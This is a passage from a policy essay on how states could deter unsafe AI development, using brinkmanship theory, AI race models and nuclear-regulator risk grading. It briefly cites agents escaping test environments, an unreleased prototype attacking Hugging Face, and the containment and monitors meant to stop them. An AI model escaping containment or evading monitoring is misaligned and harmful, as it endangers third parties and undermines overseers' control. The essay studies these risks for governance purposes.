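States that impose such a fine want the target to know which practices will bring which penalty, so uncertainty about whether the fine will follow doesn't help them. Schelling's ordinary rule, to threaten that one will act, therefore applies to them. Sanctions don't start by accident, so these states can't make their threat credible by relying on a process that nobody controls. They can instead choose a penalty that they would be willing to impose when the time came.

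Small penalties have a large advantage for the countries imposing them. If sanctions cost those countries 20 cents for every dollar of damage to the target, the crossing-based penalty in the worked example would cost them about $667 billion, paid after the harm was done. The practice-based penalty would cost them $12.5 billion, and they would still have something to gain from imposing it. Schelling observes that a threat meant to make someone act, or stop acting, often involves inflicting the punishment until they comply. Sanctions for unsafe testing could grow each week until the tests stop, whereas after a crossing there may be nothing left for the target to stop.

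Schelling's idea of raising risk in steps also applies to penalties for AI practices. Strategists used to describe American troops in Europe as a trip wire that would either set off a general war or do nothing. Schelling preferred the image of a series of wires, with the daily probability of war rising as the enemy passed each one. Similarly, an AI developer could face a small penalty for poor record-keeping, a larger one for testing hacking agents without proper containment, and a still larger one for letting a test continue after a serious alarm.

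Schelling comes closest to the problem of AI in a short passage about an opponent who may not control "his own agents, allies, or commanders". If you threaten certain war and the opponent can't call back his forces, you have to fight or back down. If you threaten a one-in-twenty chance of war, you will probably avoid war, and the threat may still deter the actions the opponent does control. This is a good argument against committing to a ruinous punishment for every AI red-line crossing, since some governments could not have prevented the crossing. But Schelling's approach only makes it less risky to threaten an opponent who can't fully comply. Penalizing unsafe practices goes further, because it requires something the government can do.

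Surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. Schelling says the same of a crisis that ends without war, and the point also applies to unsafe AI development. If cutting back on safety adds a 3% chance of a red-line crossing each year, a careless government has a 97% chance of getting through a given year without an extra crossing. It will then be tempted to cite that as evidence that its practices were fine.

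### Do wars begin by accident?

The slope works as a threat only if events can carry governments into a war they are trying to avoid. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that this idea rests heavily on one reading of July 1914, in which Europe's leaders lost control because of military timetables. Hymans and colleagues recount that Trachtenberg found little evidence for that reading. In his account, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up trying to control events rather than losing control of them. Other scholars dispute this account.

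Pottinger and Turpin (2024) draw on the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who examined the origins of nearly every war since the seventeenth century and doubted that the wars scholars had called accidental really were. They argue that a military mishap might be a pretext for a war but not its cause. *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), from the American security think tank CNAS, points to leaders who held back after dangerous incidents. In 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, and the United States did not retaliate. In January 2024, a drone strike by an Iranian-backed group killed three American soldiers, and the United States and Iran did not go to war over it.

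Schelling had already accepted part of this objection. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) wrote, "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident is dangerous mainly when leaders believe they must strike at once or lose their weapons. Keeping some bombers in the air at all times might cause more accidents but make a mistaken war less likely, because leaders who knew those bombers would survive an attack could wait for better information.

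In the discussion by Hymans and colleagues, Reid Pauly and Rose McDermott replace the slope with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on a lower ledge, perhaps hurt, but still able to choose whether to climb back up. They still think brinkmanship can work, because people choose unpredictably when frightened, angry or set on revenge. Joshua Rovner replied that such threats might do very little, neither winning concessions nor causing escalation. The book chapter *Standoffs* also casts doubt on nuclear weapons as tools of coercion, partly because they are of limited use for conquest.

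Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as an accident. The political scientist Robert Jervis called a war inadvertent if states could have avoided it without sacrificing their core values. On that definition, a war can be inadvertent even if leaders deliberately ordered every step toward it. States can stumble into wars in this sense, but that doesn't show that anything happens without a decision, which is what the roulette box requires.

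The historians' doubt has less force for AI red lines. Starting a nuclear war normally requires somebody to give an order and others to obey it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no such order. Whether an accident becomes a disaster still depends partly on people, as it did when Hugging Face stopped the intrusion. Schelling's point about bombers suggests that inspectors could look at how many barriers contain a laboratory's agents, as well as its accident record. A laboratory whose agents often get out of one enclosure but always meet a second may have many accidents and few crossings, while a laboratory with a clean record might have only one barrier to prevent a crossing.

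The historical record is also mildly reassuring about the dispute a penalty might cause. If leaders usually hold back after a provocation, sanctions on a nuclear-armed state are unlikely to lead to accidental war, though the state could still deliberately retaliate.

### Unsafe development as leverage

A government might try brinkmanship with its own AI laboratories. For example, it might declare that its companies will test dangerous systems without proper containment until other countries lift export controls on advanced chips. Schelling would recognize this as rocking the boat. A passenger who threatens to drown everyone unless the other person rows is hard to believe, but one who starts rocking the boat is more persuasive.

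The tactic meets some of the conditions for such a threat, because the government only has to make a disaster more likely, not choose one, and an escaped AI system could harm other countries. If the tests carried a 1% chance each month of a crossing that would cost a rival $2 trillion, the rival's expected loss would be $20 billion a month. But if the rival believed the chance was 0.1%, it would expect to lose only $2 billion a month. Like a crossing-based penalty, this threat is weakest against a government that doesn't take the danger seriously. The government making the threat would also expose its own people to the danger and have to admit that its laboratories were unsafe.

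A harder problem is making the promise to stop credible. The passenger rocks the boat only to make the other person row, and has no reason to continue afterward. But a government that tests dangerous AI systems also wants the systems themselves, so a rival that lifted its export controls would have little assurance that the tests would end. Access to more chips might also make the next tests more dangerous.

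It is also unclear whether the more reckless side would win. *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Powell 1988) models a crisis as a series of bargaining moves between two states, each unsure of the other's resolve. In the model, the more resolved state does not always prevail, and greater resolve can even lower a state's chance of prevailing and its expected payoff. Schram and Kenkel (2024) reach the more conventional conclusion that in what they call contests of nerves, more resolved actors take more risk and do better on average. The answer seems to depend on how the model represents the crisis, so it is a poor basis for risking an AI catastrophe.

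Later models fit AI better because they include actions that bring power as well as risk. In standard accounts of brinkmanship, the balance of military strength hardly matters. Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) adds a trade-off between power and risk, and finds that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a challenger can manage this trade-off if it has a conventional military option that can succeed without escalating further than the challenger wants. Schram and Kenkel distinguish contests of nerves from "contests of capabilities", in which states take costly actions that change the political outcome and create a risk of escalation, such as the Berlin Airlift or arming Ukraine.

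Unsafe AI development looks much more like a contest of capabilities than like rocking a boat. A government tolerates the risk because it hopes to get a better system sooner, and most of its influence over rivals would come from having that system. It would keep its safety rules loose even if that frightened nobody. There may be no simple rule for how rivals should respond. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, which models conventional wars that could turn nuclear by accident, finds that a state that allows for this danger may need to spend either more or less on conventional forces to deter an attack.

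Governments seem more likely to gain this kind of leverage by accident than on purpose. Schelling notes that a threat of this kind may exist whether or not anyone realizes it. A government that truthfully says it can't control its AI companies might receive technical help or trade concessions from frightened neighbors. Helping it once may be sensible, but if governments come to expect rewards for making their laboratories safe, they will have a reason to leave them unsafe until they are rewarded.

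Sanctions don't reward unsafe practices, but they could provoke a deliberate version of the same threat. A sanctioned government might loosen its rules further and warn other states to lift the sanctions before something escapes. If it could easily tighten the rules again, Schelling's analysis suggests that the other states might wait for it to back down, and the risk of a crossing would remain high while they waited. The other states could make backing down easier by committing in advance to end the sanctions as soon as inspectors confirmed that the laboratories were safe again.

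## Race pressures and what a penalty must outweigh

The worked example has so far fixed G, the value of cutting safety, at $50 billion, but in a race G depends on what rivals do. A government that expects a rival to take the lead may value a few months of extra speed far more than what its companies save by cutting safety, even if it fears a disaster. Race pressure is this incentive to accept more risk because a rival may otherwise get ahead. It raises the penalty that other states would have to threaten and affects which practices they should penalize.

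Formal models of this trade-off between safety and speed go back to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, each AI developer decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and the value of finishing first gives them less reason to be cautious. Each developer decides only once, so none can respond to a rival's choice. Several later models allow such responses, though most of them describe firms rather than states.

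### When racing developers stop

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that develop a dangerous technology until each decides to stop permanently. They mention in a footnote that the model may also fit countries such as the United States and China. A firm earns more as its own technology advances and less as its rival's does. As the leading firm advances, the risk of a disaster stays the same or rises, and a disaster would end all income for both firms. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so once both firms have stopped, they keep earning without risking a disaster.

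Another month of development raises a firm's future income by some percentage, but also carries some chance (the hazard) of losing all of it. A firm whose rival isn't advancing should continue as long as the percentage gain is larger than the hazard. For example, if another month adds 4% to its future income, the firm should continue when the monthly hazard is 1% and stop once it reaches 4%.

Fudenberg and Koh do not include a penalty, but it is easy to add one. Let W be the value of the firm's future income, g the percentage that another month adds to it, and h the month's hazard. A certain penalty for each further month of development then deters if it is larger than:

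W × (g − h)

If W is $1 trillion, g is 4% and h is 1%, the penalty must exceed $30 billion a month. The penalty has to provide only the deterrence that fear of disaster doesn't.

Rivalry raises g, because a firm that makes progress also takes income from the other firm. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, progress alone makes a firm's market grow at a rate of 0.3 per unit of time. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, both stop when the hazard reaches 0.3. If the firm that is ahead gets a larger share, they may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8. When the hazard starts at 0.2 and keeps growing, this can delay the stop from about time 1.0 to time 3.5.

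In this version, each firm sees immediately when the other stops, so a firm that stops at the limit can count on its rival to stop too. Fudenberg and Koh then add a random delay before the rival finds out. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind, and the hazard continues because its rival is still advancing. If the average delay is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster. With fast enough detection, the firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second.

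Low trust can also keep the race going. Fudenberg and Koh study a simplified case in which each firm would gladly stop at once if the other did, but suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may either stop immediately or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can do harm at intermediate levels of trust, because it gives each firm a reason to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

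Some AI executives describe their own position this way. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. A government in this position needs assurance about its rivals more than it needs a threat. A practice-based penalty requires inspectors, whose quick reports could provide some of that assurance. The penalty would also give each government a reason to expect the other to stop, unless it believes the other would race regardless of the penalty.

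In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a follow-up about firms by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), each firm can change its speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily on its own. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves so that capability advances no faster than safety. If the hazard from getting ahead of safety is low, only racing is an equilibrium. If it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and if it is high, only pacing is. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favor pacing.

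How long a penalty would have to last depends on the hazard. At an intermediate hazard, the firms may be racing only because each expects the other to, so a temporary penalty might be enough to move them to pacing, which would then continue without it. At a low hazard, the penalty would have to stay in force. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so a hazard that is low by that measure may still be far too high for everyone else.

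Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose capabilities stay hidden until deployment, and find that cheating becomes more attractive the longer they stay hidden, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A penalty that covered only released products would leave this incentive in place. It would also have missed the unreleased prototype that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

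### Penalizing low safety effort or penalizing speed

Governments could penalize a developer for doing too little safety work or for developing too fast. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI labs in one country and finds a large difference between the two penalties. Each lab divides its computing power between research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. The race runs from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge.

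Gan takes the main inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the labs finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a common rule that limits all the labs at once and is set to maximize their combined payoff. The labs would then take 69 months, with a catastrophe probability of about 6%. They would cut research on stronger models from 50% of their computing power to 0.06%.

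The labs race because each would delay only for a large reduction in hazard. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of all the monthly hazards, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would wait the extra month only for a reduction of at least 8.3 points. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates, which raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75. The other 7.5 points come from the prize for commercial leadership, since a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

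Gan did not measure how strongly a lead improves those odds, but chose the figure that makes the labs race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows how strong the reward for being first must be to produce such a race, and leaves open whether the reward is really that strong. The percentages illustrate one scenario and are not forecasts. These are the catastrophe probabilities in Gan's model under different rules:

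| Rule | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|
| All labs race and spend 5% of computing power on safety | 75% |
| All labs race and spend 25% on safety | 53.6% |
| One lab slows to the common rule's pace, the others race | 57% |
| Common rule that delays the labs by at most 12 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 5.8% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay, and 25% on safety | 4.1% |

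Requiring every lab to spend five times as much on safety helps, but much less than the common rule does. Part of the benefit disappears because the labs respond by speeding up, putting all their remaining computing power into research and leaving none for customers. Real labs would probably not go that far, because they need income from customers, which the model ignores. But Gan finds a similar response when safety research becomes more productive. The labs race faster, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain in safety.

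Developers could therefore all comply with a rule that fines low safety effort and still be rewarded for speed. The voluntary accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has the same gap, since it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

A penalty on speed has to offset the reward for speed. Gan doesn't calculate this penalty, but one can estimate its size from the model's numbers. Arriving a month earlier is worth about 2.75% of a lab's expected payoff, 0.25% because the payoff comes sooner and 2.5% because the lab is more likely to win the prize. At the common rule's pace, the lab's fear of catastrophe offsets only about 0.08 percentage points of this. A penalty of about 2.7% of the expected payoff for every month of earlier arrival would hold the labs to the slower pace. Under that penalty, a lab that finished in 18 months instead of 69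 would lose about three-quarters of its payoff.

The benefit of limiting speed depends on how much delay governments will tolerate. The common rule lowers the probability to 5.8% only by making the labs wait more than four extra years. With a maximum delay of one year, the probability is 47%, only a little better than the 53.6% from more safety work alone. Few governments would impose a four-year delay on their own companies, particularly if foreign companies could continue.

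Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, so it can't show directly what happens between states, but two of its results are suggestive. Two racing labs would take about 28 months and face a 53% risk, so having only two major competitors doesn't end the race. If one of three labs adopts the common rule's pace by itself, the others slow down only partly, and risk falls 27% as much as it would if all three followed the rule. A penalty that restrained only one country would probably also achieve much less than one that restrained them all.

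In practice, safety requirements can also limit speed. In Gan's model, safety research never delays other research, but an order to halt tests until containment works would delay it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, outside assessors estimate the risk at each company and the government caps it, which lowers the probability of catastrophe to about 40%. A cap on risk restrains a fast lab even if its safety budget is large. Rival states would find it easier to agree on a fixed list of required safeguards, but such a list doesn't restrain a fast lab in this way. They could partly fix this by adding conditions that a lab must meet before it trains or tests a stronger system.

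### A catastrophe that everyone shares

The labs in Gan's model give the risk of catastrophe too little weight. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first circulated in December 2025) argues that two racing states may give it no weight.

Suppose that each state could deploy an extremely powerful AI system and that the first to do so would win a prize, V. The system is safe with probability a. Otherwise, it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D. Deployment costs I, and the state that comes second wins nothing. The expected payoffs are:

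First to deploy: a × V − (1 − a) × D − I

Second: −(1 − a) × D

Both states bear the same expected cost of catastrophe, so it cancels when a state compares going first with letting the other go first. Going first is better by a × V − I, however large D is. For example, suppose V is $10 trillion, a is 60%, D is $50 trillion and I is $1 trillion. The first state to deploy loses $15 trillion on average and the other loses $20 trillion. Each would therefore rather go first, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls this the "suicide region".

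The cancellation depends on assuming that the rival will deploy anyway. Let w be the probability that the rival deploys if the first state holds back. Holding back then costs w × $20 trillion, which is less than $15 trillion whenever w is below 75%. A state that thought its rival had a 50% chance of holding back would therefore hold back too, and a larger D would make it more willing to. So a shared catastrophe cancels completely only if a state believes it can't affect whether the catastrophe happens.

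Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already begun. A RAND model that Tan discusses, by Lisa Abraham, Alvin Moon and Kavner, covers states that can still choose whether to race. In that model, restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also give up racing when the hazard is high enough, because pausing reduces the danger. Tan's conclusion is therefore too strong as a general claim, but it may hold for a government that no longer sees any chance of its rival slowing down.

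Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race if each state thinks its own system is safer. Suppose a state in the example thinks the chance of a safe outcome is 60% with its own system and 50% with its rival's. Going first then also appears to reduce the expected cost of catastrophe by $5 trillion, and a larger D strengthens this reason to race.

A penalty that only the risk-taker bears reduces the incentive to deploy first, because a state can avoid it by waiting. If the first state to deploy must pay a fine of F, its advantage falls to a × V − I − F. In the original example, any certain fine above $5 trillion would remove the incentive to go first. However, any cost that falls on both states cancels out when a state compares deploying first with waiting. If the sanctions also caused a recession that cost each state $2 trillion whichever of them had deployed, that loss would deter neither,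 since each would expect to suffer it anyway.

Tan proposes such a liability but describes it in two incompatible ways. In the text, it is a penalty for the practice: a developer deposits money in advance and forfeits it for deploying without independent safety certification, whether or not anything goes wrong. In the equations, Tan multiplies the liability by the probability that the system turns out to be unsafe, which makes it a penalty for the outcome. With a 40% chance of disaster, the outcome-based penalty would have to be $12.5 trillion to deter as well as a $5 trillion penalty that is certain to apply.

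Tan calculates that the liability must be 2D, or $100 trillion in the example, for a state to deploy only when the two states together would benefit. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit that much, but smaller amounts still discourage deployment. Taking the deposit in advance also helps because, if the first state to deploy became dominant, the others might be unable to punish it afterward. Penalties for unsafe practices during development would have the same advantage, because other states could impose them before deployment.

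A state might accept even a large penalty in exchange for dominance, so Tan also suggests sharing the benefits. If the two states agreed to split them equally, neither would gain by going first. Such a promise might be as hard to enforce as the penalty, since the winner would have to give up half the benefits.

### When sanctions cost more than they save

In the models so far, competitors race faster than is good for them. Penalties can also do harm by stopping development that was worth its risk. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) shows this in a model of competing development teams, which are closer to firms than to states. The teams race for a large prize and tend to copy whichever strategy is most successful. A team that ignores safety moves faster, but if it wins it may suffer a disaster that wipes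 out its gains.

If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, the outcome depends on the probability of disaster:

- Below 33%, teams develop unsafely and are better off as a group for doing so.
- Between 33% and 78%, the group would be better off if everyone were careful, but unsafe teams tend to take over.
- Above 78%, teams choose safety without any outside pressure.

The lower limit is the probability of disaster, p, at which unsafe teams lose as much to disasters as they gain from speed. They win prizes 1.5 times as fast as safe teams but keep only a fraction 1 − p of them, so they break even when 1.5 × (1 − p) = 1, or p is one-third.

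Han and colleagues then let safe teams punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. The punisher also loses some speed. In the middle range of risk, punishment reduces unsafe development even when the punisher loses as much speed as the target. In the low-risk range, punishment that slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little also makes teams more careful, but this over-regulation leaves the group worse off because it loses progress that was worth the risk. Rewarding safe teams with extra speed avoids this problem, so Han and colleagues consider rewards better when a technology's risk is unknown and punishment stronger when the risk is clearly high.

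For AI red lines, the low-risk range probably ends well below 33%, because a disaster in this model harms only the team that took the risk. If each disaster also caused outsiders a loss worth ten times the prize, the break-even probability would fall from 33% to about 3%. If the loss were a hundred times the prize, it would fall to about 0.3%. Over-regulation is a more realistic concern for practices that could cause only minor or local harm, which is a reason to exclude them from an international penalty.

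In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) look for a penalty that works without anyone having to measure the risk. In their model, again of development teams, two teams may promise each other before each race to develop safely. A team that breaks its promise faces punishment from the other team or from an outside institution, while a team that never promised can take risks freely.

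When the risk is low, teams that make no promise come to dominate, so the group keeps the benefits of speed. In much of the middle range of risk, the most successful teams promise safety, keep their promise and punish teams that break theirs. They also develop unsafely when a competitor refuses to promise, so refusing brings no advantage. At high risk, most teams are careful without a promise. But if punishment is weak, some teams promise safety and then cheat.

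Treaties resemble this arrangement, since they normally bind only the states that join. An AI treaty would let a state that wanted fewer restrictions decline to sign, and signatories would need to penalize only members that broke their commitments. But a state outside the treaty could endanger everyone, whereas a team in the model that makes no commitment risks only its own winnings. It would also be alarming if signatories abandoned safety whenever a rival refused to sign. Han and colleagues report similar levels of safety when committed teams stay careful even if a rival makes no commitment, though a government might still consider this too risky.

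### Could penalizing a laggard backfire?

A state that falls behind may be the most tempted to cut safety, and a penalty could put it further behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence about this temptation from 338 people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

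The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of the game's currency, but could then lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third.

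This is weak evidence. The result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance (p = 0.113) if the analysis doesn't account for players' first moves. For players who had just made an unsafe choice themselves, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. The rules also gave losing players little reason to avoid risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) points out that a player who finished behind never faced the setback. In that study, seven AI language models played the same game and differed widely in how they responded to being ahead or behind.

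Still, it is plausible that a state that has fallen behind would be more tempted to cut safety, and deterring it would then take a larger penalty. If falling behind raised the value of cutting safety from $50 billion to $80 billion, the minimum penalty in the earlier example would rise from $62.5 billion to $100 billion. A $70 billion penalty would deter a state that was level with its rivals, but would no longer be enough if that state fell behind.

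The risk that a penalty backfires also depends on its form. A fine or a tariff takes money from a state, whereas a ban on selling it advanced chips also slows its research. A state that falls behind has more reason to cut safety to catch up, though with fewer chips it may also be less able to build the most dangerous systems. A ban is probably most likely to backfire if it stays in place after the state improves its practices, because improving would then gain the state nothing. Lifting the ban promptly would make complying with safety rules the state's quickest way back into the race.

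The experiment's strongest result supports penalizing laggards despite the risk. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. A penalty that stopped a lagging state from cutting safety could therefore also remove one of the leader's reasons for cutting it. For this to work, the leader would have to face the same penalty and see that the laggard had stopped.

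## Judging the risk of a crossing from safety practices

States that penalize unsafe practices have to judge, before any crossing happens, how much a lapse in a laboratory raises the risk of one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made similar judgments about nuclear power plants since 2000. AI inspectors could borrow much of its procedure, but they would lack the risk models it relies on.

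### How the NRC grades a safety failing

The NRC's main measure is core damage frequency, roughly the probability that a reactor's core will suffer damage in a given year. Each plant has a baseline figure, which engineers calculate from a model of how its equipment and staff can fail. When inspectors find a failing, analysts estimate how much it added to the baseline and give it a color:

| Color | Added yearly probability of core damage |
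|---|---|
| Green | Very low |
| White | Up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | Up to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

After a green finding, the plant fixes the problem itself. For anything worse, the NRC can add inspections, issue orders and eventually suspend the plant's license. A red finding leads to thousands of extra hours of inspection, according to Uselding (2015) on the agency's blog.

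The grade depends on how long the failing lasted as well as how serious it was. The calculation in the NRC's *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) amounts to:

Added risk = (core damage frequency during the failing − baseline) × fraction of the year that it lasted

Suppose a plant's baseline risk is 10 in a million and a broken backup pump raises it to 250 in a million. If the plant leaves the pump broken for a tenth of the year, the added risk is 24 in a million, which is yellow. If it fixes the pump within a week, the added risk is about 5 in a million, which is white.

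Sometimes poor work at a nuclear plant causes an actual event, such as a loss of power. Analysts then calculate how likely core damage was, given that event. AI inspectors could likewise estimate how likely serious harm was after agents escaped from a test environment.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission grades a plant only on the risk that comes from its own deficient performance. If a second pump fails at random while the first is broken, the second failure doesn't make the grade worse. A practice-based penalty on states should follow the same rule, because it is meant to punish carelessness, not bad luck.

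The NRC rarely fines plants for these findings. According to *ROP Framework*, the agency's guide to its Reactor Oversight Process, the NRC used to issue fines long after the violation, and they cost much less than the repairs. It now generally reserves fines for offenses such as deliberate misreporting or discriminating against workers who raise safety concerns.

The NRC allows for uncertainty in its risk estimates in several ways. Each color band is about ten times as wide as the one below it, partly to limit false positives. Staff don't have to prove every assumption, but they must explain their assumptions openly, which also makes the analysis harder to manipulate. A panel of managers makes the final decision, and the plant can appeal. The NRC aims to finish within 255 days of first identifying a problem, which would be too slow for AI. In the Hugging Face case, only about 48 days passed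 between the first sighting of unauthorized internet access and the end of the attack.

Plants also report simple indicators every quarter. One is the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, which the NRC rates white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25. To set the yellow and red limits, analysts increased the number of shutdowns in the risk models until the probability of core damage had risen by 1 in 100,000 for yellow and 1 in 10,000 for red.

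AI lacks this step. An inspector could count how often agents get out of their test environments, but nobody can calculate whether three escapes a year are tolerable or disastrous. Even the NRC has used measures that did not work. For years it tracked recurring weaknesses in areas such as human performance, but a 2014 review found that these weaknesses did not precede a decline in a plant's performance. AI inspectors have no comparable record to test their measures against.

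### What inspectors could observe at an AI company

Computing power is probably the easiest thing to measure, because a company's records show how much it uses for safety research, for developing stronger models and for serving customers. But using a lot of it for safety research is weak evidence that staff will stop a dangerous test. OpenAI could have doubled its safety research in 2026 and still restarted its cyber tests on July 7.

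An inspector can judge the immediate danger better from containment and monitoring. The inspector can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet, whether the system that reviews agents' actions is on, and who receives its alerts. Security against theft matters too, because a thief could run a stolen model without any of its maker's safeguards.

Outside testing is easy to record but varies widely in value. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed US framework that would require CAISI, a government testing center, to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The value of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staff and tools. If CAISI were understaffed, developers could release models without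 a completed evaluation and still comply.

Inspectors could also check whether a company keeps its own promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes policies in which developers commit to testing models during training and before and after deployment, and to halting if their safeguards are inadequate. Inspectors could use records to check whether a company ran a test on time, but whether its safeguards were adequate is a judgment the company normally makes itself.

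Incident reports are hard to interpret because a laboratory with many of them may be careless, or it may be unusually good at noticing problems and honest about them. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission designed its oversight system, its commissioners asked staff to make sure it didn't discourage nuclear plants from looking for their own failings.

A safety case would bring this evidence together in a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. For a test of hacking agents, the argument might be that the agents can't leave the test environment, that monitors would catch them if they did, and that staff would then shut them down within minutes. Each claim needs its own evidence, so an inspector can look for the claim with the weakest support. OpenAI's experience in June would have been strong evidence against the last claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024)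 argues that writing out the argument helps developers and outsiders find mistakes in a risk assessment, and that regulators could use it to check compliance with safety requirements.

Skeptics doubt that AI companies will produce genuine safety cases. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI developers have taken the term from safety engineering and removed much of its meaning. In established industries, engineers argue that a system meets a limit that society has already accepted. AI has no such limit, so developers choose their own.

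*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* estimates a chance of under 20% that companies would succeed in making such cases if they build AI that surpasses top human experts within four years. It also expresses doubt that any of them would hold back without one. If that is right, a penalty for lacking a high-assurance safety case would apply to every country with a frontier company, which would amount to a ban on frontier development. Some states might want such a ban, but they should agree to it openly rather than impose it through an inspection standard that nobody can meet.

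### From compute minimums to a cap on risk

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out several ways for the US government to slow its AI companies, ranging from simple rules to a direct limit on risk. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote the proposals for domestic use but consider them broadly suitable for an international agreement.

The simplest proposed option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. Another is to require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

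The obvious way to cheat is to relabel other research as safety research. Lifland and colleagues would therefore require companies to publish the results and most of the code from work done with the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then fund all of the work and give the benefit to its competitors. But companies might keep their newest systems out of the safety work to avoid revealing how those systems work, which would make the research less useful. Lifland and colleagues suggest starting with a minimum safety share of about 5% while auditors work out the rules.

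Another option is to limit which models can help with AI research. For example, a rule might allow companies to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for this work. Auditors would have to decide which activities count as AI research, but would not have to estimate probabilities.

The most ambitious option is to cap risk directly. Several outside organizations would get the same access as each company's employees, and each would estimate the risk the company will create over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates and might require every company to stay below a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. Unlike compute minimums, a cap rewards anything that lowers a company's risk, such as using a slower but more transparent type of model or withdrawing one that has misbehaved.

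Lifland and colleagues derive the 1% figure from the scenario that Gan also used, in which a cap lowers the risk from 75% to about 40%. Divided among three companies, that is roughly 1% per company per month. They assume that the cap could lower the risk this much while keeping the United States ahead of China.

A monthly cap on risk limits the total risk only if the dangerous period is short. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together reach a total risk of 40% after about 17 months. If slower development stretched the period to 30 months, the total would be about 60%, and holding it at 40% would require a monthly cap of less than 0.6% per company.

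Even the lower figure is extremely lax by the standards of other industries. Lifland and colleagues note that US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 11% a year, which is more than a thousand times the increase in core damage risk that counts as red at a nuclear plant. Core damage also does not necessarily kill anyone.

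Lifland and colleagues also chose their number in an unusual way. Khlaaf and Myers West recount that the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit on the risk from nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, because people already accept everyday risks of that size. Lifland and colleagues instead start from what the United States could achieve while competing with China. Other countries have no reason to accept that starting point, because they would share the risk but not the American lead.

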